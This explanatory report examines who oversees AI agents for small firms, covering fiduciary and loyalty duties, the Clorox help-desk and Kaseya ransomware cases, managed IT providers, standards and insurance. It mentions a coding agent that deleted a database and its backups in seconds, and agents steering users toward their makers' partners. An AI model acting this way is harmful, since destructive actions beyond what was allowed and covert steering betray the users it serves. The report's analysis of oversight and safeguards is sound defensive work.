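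A federal rule seems to have had a larger effect. The US Department of Labor proposed holding brokers to a fiduciary standard when they advised on retirement accounts. It finalised the rule in 2016, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 2018. Egan, Ge and Tang found that sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52% after the proposal, partly because insurers offered relatively more low-expense ones. According to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*, they also estimated that investors' average expenses fell by 10% and that risk-adjusted returns rose by 0.92 percentage points. Other changes in the market can affect a comparison over time, so the smaller estimate from the state borders is more reliable.

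A fiduciary duty is most useful against bias from payment. It would have done less for the Canadian clients, because their advisers handled clients' money much as they handled their own. The duty of care in principle requires an adviser to study the evidence, but a diligent adviser can still draw the wrong conclusion. The duty doesn't eliminate misconduct either. Egan, Matvos and Seru found that investment advisers were more likely than brokers to have been disciplined and less likely to lose their jobs over it. This doesn't mean the duty made them worse, because investment advisers may serve more ordinary households.

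The furniture company must weigh the overseer's conflicts of interest against its fee. In the first section's example, hiring a specialist for $500 a month left the company $300 better off, until a commission led the specialist to choose an agent that cost $350 too much. A duty that stopped the specialist from taking the commission would restore the $300 gain. The cost of complying might raise the fee, but hiring the specialist would still be worthwhile as long as the fee stayed below $800.

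### A duty of loyalty for AI agents

Lawmakers could also place such a duty on the companies behind the agent. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) propose a duty of loyalty for the developers who train the underlying models and for the companies that offer agents to users. Their brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, *Designing Loyalty*, recommends starting with consumer agents in fields such as finance and healthcare, where professionals already have similar duties.

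One example is Amazon's shopping agent, which can buy products from other companies' websites. Amazon earns money from its own sales and from advertisers, and shoppers don't learn how the agent weighs Amazon's interests against their own. An AI travel agent could similarly book a partner company's expensive hotel without mentioning a cheaper one with better reviews.

Existing law probably doesn't cover this. Courts treat software as a tool of the person who uses it, and an AI agent has no money with which to pay damages. The companies behind it are unlikely to count as the user's agents in the legal sense either, because that relationship requires the user to have direct control. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want Congress to create the duty by statute, limited to what the user has delegated. It would contain four obligations:

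- Companies must disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees.
- They must not let the agent steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm the user's interests.
- They may use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
- For certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services, they must get the user's consent before the agent acts.

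The ban on steering is the most valuable of these. Disclosure helps only a user who has the time and skill to assess it, and a user who never sees the rejected hotels can't tell how much a referral fee influenced the choice. The consent requirement is less promising, because paid testers in the Anthropic experiment described earlier approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Prompts limited to rare, important decisions might work better, but a company could also use the user's approval to shift blame onto the user.

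If companies obeyed the duty, users would have less need for an intermediary to protect them from biased agents. They would still need one just as much for incompetent agents, because the proposal includes a duty of loyalty but not a duty of care. For example, the coding agent that deleted a database and its backups in nine seconds was not serving anyone's commercial interest, and someone would still have to configure such an agent safely.

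The duty would also be hard to enforce unless someone looks for breaches. Suppose a disloyal agent overpays an affiliated supplier by $15 on each of the furniture company's 20 monthly orders. The company loses $300 a month, but each invoice looks normal and no single overcharge is worth a lawsuit. A specialist with 40 such clients would see 800 orders a month and could compare them with market prices. Genasci Smith and colleagues themselves doubt that private lawsuits would be enough, since the harm is usually small and invisible to the user. They propose that companies report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but a company that profits from steering is unlikely to report it.

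The brief also recommends digital credentials that show who the user is, which company controls the agent and what the user has authorised it to do. Agents now often log in with the user's own credentials, so a bank or shop can't tell the agent from the user. The new credentials would replace some of an overseer's work, because a supplier could refuse an order above the agent's spending limit even if nobody was monitoring the agent.

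The proposal currently has no legal force. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act was still a discussion draft in August 2026. It would require agent providers to register with the FTC and prohibit agents from benefiting the provider at the user's expense. The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but its AI cases in 2024 mostly concerned exaggerated advertising, such as DoNotPay's claims about its AI lawyer. In recent years it has also used its power over unfair practices against manipulative website designs, which might be a precedent for acting against agents that steer their users. Genasci Smith and colleagues consider it unclear whether the FTC will use this power against such agents.

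The furniture company might get little protection even if Congress adopted the whole proposal, because it is a business and the proposal is for consumers. The duty would probably cover the owner's personal investment agent but not the agent that orders garden benches. Where it applied, the duty might also bind some intermediaries, since the brief covers any company that puts an agent into operation for users, which could include a specialist who sets one up and runs it for a client. Such a specialist would have to disclose a vendor's commission and could not let it distort which products the agent buys.

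## Two failures at outside IT providers: Clorox and Kaseya

A duty of loyalty does little about an overseer who is careless or whose tools are hijacked. Both have happened at outside IT providers. In 2023 hackers got into the network of bleach maker Clorox, allegedly by phoning its IT service desk and asking for passwords. In 2021 criminals took over a Kaseya tool that providers use to manage their clients' computers, and locked the files of up to 1,500 businesses. Neither case involved an AI agent, but in both, an outside company had the power to change its clients' systems, as a specialist overseeing AI agents would.

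### The calls to Clorox's service desk

Cognizant, a large IT services company, had run Clorox's service desk since 2013. Employees who lost a password phoned the desk, whose staff could issue a new one. Clorox sued Cognizant in a California court in July 2025, and most of the public account of the attack consists of allegations from that complaint.

Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) describes the written procedure that Clorox says it gave the desk. Staff were supposed to send callers to MyID, a Clorox tool that verified employees and let them reset their own passwords. If MyID wasn't available, staff had to ask for the caller's MyID user name and manager's name. After any reset, they had to email the employee and the manager.

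The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* gives the fullest account of what allegedly happened instead. On 11 August 2023, someone posing as an employee asked for a new password for Okta, the service that controlled logins to Clorox's network. The help-desk worker told the caller to connect to the company's private network first. The caller didn't have that password either, so the worker reset both. The caller then said that multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone, wasn't working, and the worker reset that too. In later calls that day, help-desk staff repeated some of these resets and changed the phone number that received the codes. Clorox alleges that nobody ever checked the caller's identity or sent the emails.

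The intruder used this login to gather information and identified a second employee, who worked in IT security. With two more calls, the intruder obtained new credentials for that employee's account, which had privileged access to the network. Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours. To contain it, the company took its systems offline, paused manufacturing and processed orders by hand for weeks.

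Clorox puts the damage at $380 million. About $49 million of that went on repairs, and most of the rest is lost business. The company has recovered $100 million from insurers.

The complaint quotes recordings of the calls, which makes it stronger than a typical allegation, but Clorox chose the extracts. Maxie Reynolds, a security expert not involved in the case, told Reuters that a fair evaluation would need the full transcripts, but that the desk was negligent if the hackers really only had to ask (Reuters report in Carrier Management).

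### Assurances without a check

Clorox did pay attention to its service desk. Its service desk manager met Cognizant's managers every week. The complaint also describes an exchange from February 2023, which Karabus reports in *$380M lawsuit claims intruder got Clorox’s passwords from Cognizant simply by asking*. Clorox's manager had asked Cognizant to deal with an update to the reset procedure, and after some reminders the head of the desk marked the task complete with the comment "Educated the team".

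Clorox calls that comment "a blatant lie". Even if it was true, the staff may have attended a training session and then gone on as before. Managers who meet once a week can't easily tell whether the training changed anything, because neither side is listening to the calls. Press accounts of the complaint describe no independent check before the attack.

Clorox could have run such a check cheaply by having somebody phone the desk and pretend to be a locked-out employee. If staff skip the identity check on one call in five, ten test calls have an 89% chance of catching at least one lapse. If they skip it on one call in twenty, ten calls have only a 40% chance, and it takes 45 calls to reach 90%. Test calls work on the same principle as planting known errors in an AI agent's output, but they are much easier to devise than convincing errors.

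The confirmation emails could also have served as a check, because a manager who got an unexpected one after the first reset might have raised the alarm while the caller was still on the phone. But the same people who allegedly skipped the identity check were supposed to send the emails, so both safeguards failed together. Software that sent the email automatically after every reset would have avoided this dependence on the same people.

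The procedure itself had a weakness. An outsider can often find the name of someone's manager on a professional networking site, and a user name is not very secret. A well-prepared caller might have passed the check even if the staff had followed every step.

### What was Cognizant hired to do?

Cognizant has not publicly offered a different version of the calls. CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication* quotes its reply in full. Cognizant says that Clorox hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it "reasonably performed", and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. The company also calls it shocking that a company of Clorox's size had "such an inept internal cybersecurity system".

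This defence has some merit. One reset password should not be enough to stop a manufacturer's production, and a stricter design would have prevented a phone-based service desk from resetting an IT security employee's login. But a narrow task can still be dangerous, because anyone who can issue a new password and cancel multi-factor authentication can let a stranger in, however the contract describes the job.

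A California judge took a similar view in March 2026, dismissing Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation but letting most of the suit proceed, according to *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026). The other claims in the original complaint were breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, and gross negligence (an extreme departure from ordinary care).

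Gross negligence matters because the contract's limits on damages did not apply to it. The law firm Hunton explains in *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?* that the 2013 agreement capped the damages Cognizant could owe and excluded consequential damages, which are indirect losses and often include lost sales. Certain obligations about data were also exempt from these limits. About $330 million of the $380 million claim is for losses other than repairs, so most of it may depend on these exceptions. The judge declined to strike the $380 million claim and treated the handling of credentials as a critical security function rather than routine administration.

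That ruling came at an early stage, when a judge asks only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. The judge did not decide whether Cognizant was negligent or what it owes, and neither company appears to have announced a settlement since. Hunton expects the ruling to give Clorox leverage in negotiations whether or not the cap is eventually enforced. Cognizant's *Form 10Q Q1 2026* (2026) includes a general warning to investors, which doesn't refer to Clorox, that courts may not always enforce the liability limits in its contracts.

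A small client would have much less leverage. Suppose the furniture company pays a provider $500 a month to oversee its agent, under a contract that caps damages at one year's fees. If the provider misses an error that costs $40,000, the company can recover at most $6,000, and a lawsuit could easily cost more than that. Suing for negligence outside the contract may not help, because the economic loss doctrine lets courts reject negligence claims for purely financial harm. *Negligence* (2026) summarises a case in which two IT companies used this defence when a client sued them after a ransomware attack. The judge dismissed some claims and let others proceed.

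The cap also weakens the provider's reason to be careful. With the first section's figures, an overstretched specialist's inattention costs the client an average of $600 a month (a 5% chance of an error × a 30-point drop in the catch rate × $40,000). With damages capped at $6,000, it costs the provider an average of at most $90 a month. If proper checking takes even two extra hours a month, the provider probably saves money by skipping it. An exception for gross negligence helps in extreme cases, but it may never apply to a specialist who merely has too many clients.

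Clorox also depended on Cognizant after the attack. It alleges that Cognizant took over an hour to reinstall a security tool the intruder had removed, which should have taken less than 15 minutes, and mishandled database recovery. A client can hardly replace the company that knows its systems during an emergency, even if that company let the intruder in.

### How one tool reached 1,500 businesses

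The Clorox attack hit one client of one provider. The Kaseya attack, two years earlier, went through dozens of providers at once.

Kaseya is an American software company whose customers include many managed service providers. Its product VSA lets a provider manage thousands of computers from one screen. The provider runs a VSA server, and every client computer has a small program that carries out instructions from it. Kaseya calls this program an agent, but it has no AI. The program needs deep access to the computer because it installs updates and changes settings without anyone present.

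On Friday 2 July 2021, at the start of a US holiday weekend, criminals using the REvil ransomware attacked VSA servers that providers ran themselves. Flaws that Kaseya had not yet fixed let them get past the login without a valid password. They then used VSA for its ordinary purpose, sending an update to the client computers. The update, disguised as a Kaseya fix, switched off parts of Microsoft's antivirus software and encrypted the files. The computers accepted it because they were set up to follow instructions from that server.

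Kaseya shut down its hosted version of VSA and told customers to switch off their own VSA servers. It estimated that the attackers had directly compromised fewer than 60 of its customers and, through them, fewer than 1,500 other businesses. Those upper limits work out to an average of 25 clients for each compromised provider. The attackers demanded $70 million for a key that would unlock all the victims' data. Kaseya obtained a working key about three weeks after the attack.

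Some victims had probably never heard of Kaseya. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop closed most of its roughly 800 shops because its tills stopped working. A company that supplied and maintained the tills was a Kaseya customer, though Coop itself was not.

Even a careful provider that had installed every available update could have passed the ransomware on to its clients. Dutch security researchers had privately warned Kaseya about several flaws in April, and Kaseya had fixed some of them but was still working on others when the attack came. A client would not have discovered this risk by testing its provider's staff with trick phone calls.

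The damage could also have been much worse. Kaseya said its customers looked after 800,000 to a million small businesses, so the attack reached fewer than two in a thousand of them. The attack did not affect the version that Kaseya hosted itself, and many providers disconnected their servers in time.

### Why shared providers fail all at once

Imagine 100 firms that each look after their own systems, and each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. The failures are independent, so trouble at one firm says nothing about the others. Now imagine that all 100 hire the same provider, which has a 1% chance of a failure that affects every client. The average number of failures is one a year in both cases, but the distribution is completely different:

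| In a given year | 100 independent firms | 100 firms with one provider |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no firm fails | 36.6% | 99% |
| Chance that exactly one firm fails | 37.0% | 0% |
| Chance that five or more fail | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | practically zero | 1% |

In most years, clients of a shared provider have no trouble. If they compared their experiences, they would conclude that the provider was excellent, and they could go on thinking so for decades.

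A single firm's own risk is 1% either way, but it loses more on average if it fails alongside 99 others, because it has to wait for help. Suppose the provider can restore five clients a day, and each client loses $2,000 per day offline. If the furniture company were the only client affected, it would be back within a day and lose $2,000. If all 100 fail together, the last five clients wait 20 days, and the average loss is about $21,000.

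Whether the shared provider is still worth having depends on how quickly the firm could recover without it. If the owner would need a week to recover alone, the loss would be $14,000, and the provider would have to be only one and a half times as safe as the owner to make up for the queue. Many providers probably are, because shop owners have little time for security. If the owner could get help elsewhere and recover in a day, the provider would have to be more than ten times as safe.

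A generous liability clause is also worth least when one failure affects many clients, because the provider may be unable to compensate them all. A provider that owed one client $40,000 a year could pay it out of its fees or insurance. If it owed 100 clients $40,000 each in the same month, the total would be $4 million, and a small provider would probably go bankrupt.

The example also assumes that a provider's risk stays at 1% however many clients it has, which is optimistic when attackers are involved. Breaking into a provider with 100 clients may take only a little more work than breaking into one firm, and it pays far better, so large providers attract more attempts. But they can also afford better defences, and it is hard to know which effect is larger.

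### When the provider holds the permissions of many agents

Providers are already moving into this work. In November, Cognizant itself announced a managed service for running Anthropic's Claude in clients' operations (Cognizant, 2026). A provider that looks after ordering agents for 40 shops might hold supplier logins and payment permissions for all 40. An intruder who got into the provider's control screen could raise every agent's spending limit and change the delivery address. The agents would then place orders through valid accounts, so the orders would look normal to each supplier.

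The Kaseya attackers used the same kind of channel that lets a specialist correct forty clients' settings after one failure. A provider can reduce the danger by changing two clients' settings first and waiting a day before changing the rest, which also catches its own mistakes. But an intruder in control of the provider's system could skip the wait unless a separate system enforces it. Urgent security fixes can't always wait a day, either.

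Separate logins for each client would help too, as long as one master password doesn't open them all. Rom Carmel, whose company Apono sells tools for temporary access, told Security Boulevard that companies should grant access only for the short periods when someone needs it. That advice fits both cases. A provider that needs an hour a week to adjust an agent's settings doesn't need that access at other times, such as over a holiday weekend.

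Some protections work only if the client controls them. The furniture company can set a monthly limit at its bank, so that an agent with altered settings still can't spend more. It can keep a backup that the provider can't delete, and have the agent's records sent straight to the owner as well as to the provider. The owner doesn't have to read them every day, but if something goes wrong, the owner can use them to see what happened without relying on the provider's word. The owner can also have a friend phone the provider, claim to be the owner and ask for a higher spending limit, a kind of test Clorox apparently never ran.

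The contract should specify each side's duties in more detail than "monitoring". Suppose the agent starts ordering far too many benches on a Saturday, and the provider's software sends the owner an alert that nobody reads until Monday. The owner thought the provider would stop the agent, but the provider says it was hired to watch and report, which it did. The contract covered observation but not intervention, and the two sides find this out only after the benches arrive. A clause naming who may pause the agent, and how quickly they must do it, would settle this in advance.

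Attackers caused the damage in both the Clorox and Kaseya cases, but AI agents can fail together without an attacker. If a vendor updates the model behind an agent and the new version misreads delivery dates, every business that uses it may have the problem on the same morning. This would happen whether 100 owners supervise their own agents or share one provider, so avoiding a shared provider doesn't make their failures independent. If the vendor lets customers choose when to update, a provider could limit the problem by trying the new version at two clients and updating the others only after those two clients' deliveries arrive on time.

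## Managed IT providers that offer to oversee clients' AI agents

Managed service providers (MSPs), like those caught up in the Kaseya attack, now offer to oversee clients' AI agents. Unlike the ad agencies and financial advisers in earlier sections, they would supervise AI agents in the full sense. But the service is new, and most published accounts of it come from people who sell it or who sell software to MSPs. Nobody seems to have counted how many agent errors MSPs catch.

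### An invoice agent at a 40-person firm

Consider a company with 40 employees that fits kitchens. Its agent reads the invoices that suppliers email, matches each one to an order, enters it in the accounts and schedules the payment. The company has no IT staff, so it pays an MSP to look after the agent. Some of that work takes technical skill, and some takes knowledge that only the company has:

| Task | Technical skill | Knowledge of the business |
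|---|---|---|
| Listing the agents | Finding every agent and add-in that can reach company data | Knowing which ones the staff need |
| Limiting permissions | Giving the agent its own login, which can't add suppliers or change bank details | Deciding how much it may pay without asking |
| Setting approval points | Making the software hold a payment until someone approves it | Choosing which payments to hold and who approves them |
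| Reading logs | Noticing an unusual login or run of payments | Knowing that the company ordered extra stock that week |
| Reviewing outputs | Checking that amounts and suppliers match the orders | Knowing that a worktop arrived cracked and the supplier agreed to halve the bill |
| Stopping the agent | Disabling its login and cancelling queued payments | Knowing which suppliers stop deliveries when a payment is late |
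| Reporting | Collecting figures on errors, changes and pauses | Deciding whether the agent is still worth having |

Even listing the AI tools a client uses can be hard. Fairfield (2026), in *MSPs On Customers Rushing To Deploy AI*, quotes Brenda Scott of the Texas MSP GSC Technologies, who often finds employees using several AI tools before their employer has decided anything about AI. Some are desktop apps or add-ins for Office and the browser. At the kitchen company, a search might show that the bookkeeper, without the owner's knowledge, installed an email assistant that can read every invoice.

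Permissions matter most when an agent acts too fast for anyone to stop it, as in the nine-second database deletion described earlier. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, the agent, at a company called PocketOS, used an API token (a kind of password for software) with too many permissions. A competent MSP could have restricted that token's permissions while knowing very little about PocketOS's business.

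Approval points need both kinds of knowledge. If somebody has to approve all 300 of the kitchen company's monthly invoices, the review is likely to become what Business of Tech, a news service for MSPs, calls a rubber stamp. That happened with many of Anthropic's paid testers. The company could instead hold only payments above $5,000 and payments to new suppliers or changed bank accounts, which might leave 40 approvals a month. The MSP can build the rule, but someone who knows whether the ovens arrived should approve the payments.

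Reviewing outputs is slow work for an outsider. If the agent gets six of the 300 invoices wrong and the MSP checks 20 at random, the MSP has about a one-in-three chance of seeing any of the six. It would do better to check the invoices most likely to be wrong, such as those with a discount or a part delivery, but the company has to tell it which suppliers send these.

### Whether MSPs should govern the agents

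In ITPro's *The managed service category nobody's named. Yet*, Tricia Carroll writes, "Customers deploy the agents, but MSPs should govern them." When an employee sends a support ticket to the wrong department, everyone knows who that employee reports to, but it is less clear who an agent reports to. Carroll thinks MSPs are best placed to oversee agents because they already know their clients' workflows and sensitive data. They also did similar work when they took over the continuous upkeep of clients' laptops and phones.

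Carroll divides the job into a one-time project and an ongoing service. The project is setting up the agent, including defining success and mapping the risks. The service is monitoring the agent, reviewing its outputs and keeping an audit trail for as long as the client uses it, because the client's processes and the rules it must follow keep changing. The division is sensible, and many small firms have nobody else to do the ongoing work. But Carroll works for monday.com, a software vendor, and presents agent oversight to MSPs as a source of recurring revenue. The slogan also covers only the jobs of the customer and the MSP, and omits the vendor whose software may have caused the error.

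Some MSP executives are less eager to govern clients' AI. Michael Goldstein of the Florida MSP Entech told CRN that AI security is usually "a management issue", because executives have to understand what they are exposing the company to. Stanley Louissaint, who runs the New Jersey MSP Fluid Designs, said clients announce what AI they are installing without asking for an opinion. Fluid Designs explains the risks, recommends safeguards and leaves the decision to the client.

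That is the right answer for most of the last column in the table. An MSP should not decide how much a kitchen company may pay a supplier without asking. The answer also suits MSPs, since a client who ignored a warning will find it harder to blame them. But it works only if clients listen. Goldstein says of AI that clients "just want it," and finds it hard to sell them even an assessment of whether they are ready.

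MSPs also can't oversee agents they don't know about. Inforcer, which sells software to MSPs, surveyed 406 of them. 14% said they had full visibility of the AI tools their customers use, and 63% said they had partial visibility. Among customers paying for Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot, 56% had neither of two basic protections switched on: rules that stop sensitive data from leaving the company, and labels that mark files as confidential. 16% had both. Inforcer profits if MSPs worry about this, but the MSPs it surveyed had little reason to understate what they knew.

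Few MSPs appear to have much experience governing their own use of AI. Dan Wensley, chief executive of the Global Technology Industry Association (GTIA), a trade body for IT providers, said in August that 97% of MSPs use AI internally but only 20% have "real governance around it". He put the share with a formal strategy for making money from AI slightly higher, at 25%. RCPmag's *GTIA Launches Tremendous AI Initiative for MSP Education & Support* (2026) reports these figures, which don't separate agents from ordinary chatbots, so the share of MSPs that run agents in their own operations could be far below 97%.

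One exception is MIPGlobal, an MSP in Calgary that has replaced one vendor's tools with agents it built itself, saving about $1,200 a month (Fairfield, 2026, *AI Coding Upends The MSP Software Model*). A firm like that has probably seen its own agents fail and can tell a client how they failed.

The most favourable evidence for MSPs comes from a survey of 1,600 people by Cynet, a security software company. SC Media's *MSPs lead in AI security adoption over in-house teams, report finds* (2026) reports that 60% of in-house security teams had an incident in the past two years, compared with 22% of MSP clients. However, a company with its own security team is usually bigger and attracts more attacks, and it may also be better at noticing them. The survey also counted security incidents, which don't include ordinary mistakes by an agent, such as paying full price for a cracked worktop.

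### The GTIA alliance and the missing standard

Clients have little evidence for judging which MSP should oversee their agents. In *Who qualifies to be an MSP?* (Horton, 2026), Wensley said that "anybody could hang out a shingle and call themselves an MSP" and that there was no way to measure how well an MSP keeps its customers secure. GTIA is working with Texas A&M University on a self-regulatory body for IT providers, the Consortium for Responsible IT Services, but expects the full framework to take two to three years. Wensley wants the industry to write its own rules before governments impose them, as a UK cyber security bill would do for larger MSPs.

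GTIA launched the Managed Intelligence Alliance in October 2026. It plans to publish standards for MSPs that run AI services for small and medium-sized businesses, and to accredit those that meet them. According to ChannelBuzz.ca's *Who's accountable when managed AI goes wrong?* (2026), the alliance first met on 23 November. Its director, Carlo Tortora Brayda, hopes for a first standard around October 2027 and real adoption in the six months after that. The alliance will draw on existing frameworks, such as the international AI management standard ISO 42001, but Brayda says they were not designed for the relationship between an MSP and a small business.

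The idea came from Pax8, an online marketplace where MSPs buy the software they resell. Channel Insider's *Pax8 Backs GTIA Alliance for Vendor-Neutral AI Standards* (2026) reports that Pax8 took it to GTIA because the need for standards went beyond one vendor's partners. Pax8's Rob Rae said, "We're not neutral," at a press conference covered by Channel Dive, and pointed out that some MSPs will never use Pax8. Rae now chairs the alliance and sits on GTIA's board (IT Business Net, *GTIA Launches Managed Intelligence Alliance*, 2026).

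*GTIA launches managed intelligence alliance for SMB AI* (Lagonsin, 2026) lists ten founding members in addition to Pax8, the charter member. At least six of these eleven companies sell technology to MSPs: Pax8, Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Cynet, NinjaOne and Rev.io. Others, such as New Charter and Sourcepass, are in the MSP business. The executive council that sets the alliance's direction also has eleven seats, shared between vendors and MSPs. If these eleven companies fill them, vendors will have a majority.

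This matters because the alliance hopes to settle, among other questions, who is accountable when an AI system that an MSP manages goes wrong. Suppose a vendor updates the model behind the invoice agent, and the agent starts reading credit notes as invoices. The kitchen company then pays a supplier $3,000 that the supplier owed it. The vendor would probably want the standard to make MSPs test every update before their clients get it. An MSP would rather have vendors announce updates early and let customers postpone them. But vendors and MSPs could easily agree that a client who accepted the risk of using an agent should bear the loss. The kitchen company would want either of them to refund the $3,000 first and argue about the cause later, but the alliance's founding members include no customers and no group that represents small businesses.

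Business of Tech reports that vendors are changing their terms to make whoever operates an agent responsible for what it does. Even a voluntary standard that repeated those terms would give them more weight, because a court deciding whether a managed IT provider was negligent may consider what the industry regards as good practice.

There are still reasons to involve vendors. Only they can build some of what a good standard would require, such as a complete record of an agent's actions or a way to delay a model update, and Microsoft is more likely to support a standard it helped write. Brayda expects MSPs to make up most of the technical committee that does the detailed work, and every GTIA member can comment on drafts. GTIA also doesn't need the vendors' money. ITPro's *GTIA charts new course with bold funding model and renewed purpose* reports that an endowment from the sale of a training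 business pays for its operations. The endowment makes GTIA harder to pressure, but it doesn't give customers a seat. A public comment period would help more if small businesses used it.

### What Cyber Verify shows

Another trade body, MSPAlliance, already offers a certification programme called Cyber Verify, which assesses how MSPs protect data and manage risk. In June 2026 it added AI indicators to the programme's dashboard, which lists the outside products an MSP depends on (MSPAlliance, 2026). The indicators distinguish between tools in which AI has little effect, tools in which it works under supervision, and tools in which it can act more freely or reach sensitive data. MSPAlliance's chief executive, Charles Weaver, said AI was no longer a feature but "a privileged actor".

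Clients can see the dashboard too. If the kitchen company's MSP uses a remote-management tool whose AI changes settings by itself, a fault in that AI could reach every client, much as the hijacked Kaseya tool did. An owner who sees the indicator can ask who approves those changes.

But the AI addition covers the MSP's own tools. It doesn't test whether the MSP would notice a wrong invoice or how quickly it could stop the agent. An MSP's dashboard could show no problems even if nobody reads its clients' logs.

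### How MSPs get paid

An MSP can earn money from an agent in several ways, and most of them give it a reason to sell more agents or to leave a faulty one running. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the MSP resells the invoice agent for $600 a month, keeps 20% as its margin, and charges $200 a month to oversee it. It earns $320 a month. If it persuades the kitchen company to add a second agent on the same terms to answer customers' emails, it earns $640. The company pays another $800 a month, and if the new agent saves only $500 of staff time a month, the company is $300 worse off.

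Vendors also offer MSPs rewards. According to another Business of Tech briefing, Anthropic is expanding its partner network from roughly 100 companies to a target of several thousand, in four tiers with incentives at each. ChannelBuzz.ca reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has rebuilt its MSP programme around AI agents and tied more of its funding to "tagged revenue", which presumably means sales that AWS can trace to a particular MSP. An MSP close to the next tier has a reason to recommend that vendor's agent even if a rival's agent reads invoices better, and the client usually doesn't know the MSP's tier.

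Usage charges can reward an MSP for waste or penalize it, depending on its contract with the client. Many vendors bill by how much work the model does. Suppose a fault makes the invoice agent reread the whole mailbox for every invoice, so its usage bill rises from $400 to $1,000 a month. If the MSP adds a 20% markup to usage, the fault raises its income from $80 to $200. If it has promised the client a flat price, it loses $600 and will want to fix the fault quickly. Business of Tech advises MSPs to rewrite their contracts so that they don't carry this risk. A flat price protects the client better against waste, but it gives the MSP a reason to switch to a cheaper model that makes more mistakes.

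Fairfield (2026) reports in *Pax8 CEO Scott Chasin* that Pax8's chief executive expects a blend of usage fees, management fees and payment by results. Whether payment by results serves the client's interests depends on which result is rewarded. If the MSP's fee rises with the staff time an agent saves, each approval lowers the fee. Dropping the kitchen company's 40 monthly approvals, at three minutes each, would save two hours a month and raise the MSP's fee, but it would also make it easier for the agent to pay a fraudster.

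An MSP that oversees agents it installed is checking its own work. If it gave the invoice agent permission to change bank details, it would have to disclose that in an honest monthly report. Business of Tech recommends, for commercial reasons, that MSPs sell oversight separately from installation, at its own price. A separate price would also let the client buy the two services from different companies, which removes most of the self-review but requires a second contract and means the two companies can blame each other. MIPGlobal's approach, in which the MSP builds its own agents, increases the self-review. Such an MSP has no reason to favor a vendor's product for the margin, but it would design, install and inspect any of its own agents that a client used.

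Clients may also not know who does the checking. Pax8 sells AI services that its own staff can carry out under the MSP's name. One of these assesses whether a client is ready for Microsoft's Copilot. The kitchen company might think its familiar local provider had judged Copilot suitable, when the judgement came from Pax8, a marketplace that sells Copilot licences.

Planting an error to test the overseer is easy, at least with invoices. The bookkeeper could resend an invoice the company has already paid, with a new date and number, and see whether anyone objects before the payment goes out.

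### Engineers who work for the AI labs

Large companies may be able to turn to AI developers instead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced this year that they would build big teams to install AI at enterprise customers, according to RCPmag. OpenAI reportedly hired only a fraction of the 10,000 people it had planned. MJ Shoer, GTIA's chief community officer, objects that without neutral standards these engineers will promote "whatever benefits the company that's hired them".

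Shoer speaks for the labs' competitors, but the point is fair. An OpenAI engineer is unlikely to tell a customer that a rival's model would do the job at half the price. But the customer knows who employs the engineer, so the conflict is at least obvious. An MSP with a top-tier partnership may have much the same bias while looking independent.

The lab's engineer may also be the better overseer in some cases. If the invoice agent misreads credit notes because the model changed, someone at the lab could trace the fault and perhaps get it corrected, while an MSP would have to report it to the vendor and wait. When the cause is in dispute, neither is a good judge, because the engineer has a reason to blame the settings the MSP chose and the MSP has a reason to blame the model.

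A 40-person kitchen company is unlikely to get an AI lab's engineer, but it might get help from an AI engineer at its managed IT provider. ChannelBuzz.ca reports that Lyra, one of the alliance's founders, is placing AI engineers inside the managed IT providers it owns. Those engineers would see many small clients' agents and would not be paid by an AI lab.

### Whether insurance covers an agent's mistake

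If a managed IT provider's oversight fails and the client wins damages, the provider may have to rely on its insurance to pay them. The relevant policy is usually technology errors and omissions (E&O) cover, which pays when a provider's professional mistake costs a client money. Whether it covers an AI agent's mistake depends on the policy's terms, which are changing with each year's renewals.

Until recently most policies didn't mention AI, so insurers and policyholders could argue after a loss about whether it was covered. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a guide from the law firm Fenwick, describes two responses from insurers. Some now exclude errors or decisions by AI from E&O policies. Others add wording that expressly covers AI only in listed situations, which can leave the customer with less coverage than a policy that didn't mention AI. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan describe the same split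 in a summary of a report from the Lloyd's insurance market.

The exclusions can be broad. Jeziorski (2026), in *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions*, reports that insurers have added exclusions for claims arising from "autonomous decision-making systems", a description that fits AI agents fairly well. Jeziorski works for Founder Shield, which arranges insurance, and urges companies to buy AI cover, but Fenwick describes the market similarly.

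Suppose the MSP mistakenly sets the invoice agent's payment limit too high, and the agent pays a fake invoice for $40,000. The kitchen company would say that a person at the MSP made an error, which is what E&O insurance covers. The insurer might reply that the loss arose out of an autonomous system's decision. Fenwick says coverage usually depends more on the legal nature of the claim than on the technology, which favours the company, but a broadly worded exclusion could still block the claim. The insurer Chubb advises buyers to check whether their policy's definition of "professional services" includes AI-generated errors, and to assume that AI may make their cover ambiguous.

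Coverage also depends on the cause of the loss. If a criminal had broken into the agent and made the same payment, a cyber policy might have covered it, because insurers have mostly kept covering break-ins that involve AI.

LaPorte, in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*, reports that US state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from standard liability policies. This figure is less relevant to MSPs than it seems, because the standard exclusion that the industry introduced in January 2026 applies to general liability insurance, which covers things like injuries and damaged property. A $40,000 payment to a fraudster is neither, so that insurance probably would not have covered it even before the change.

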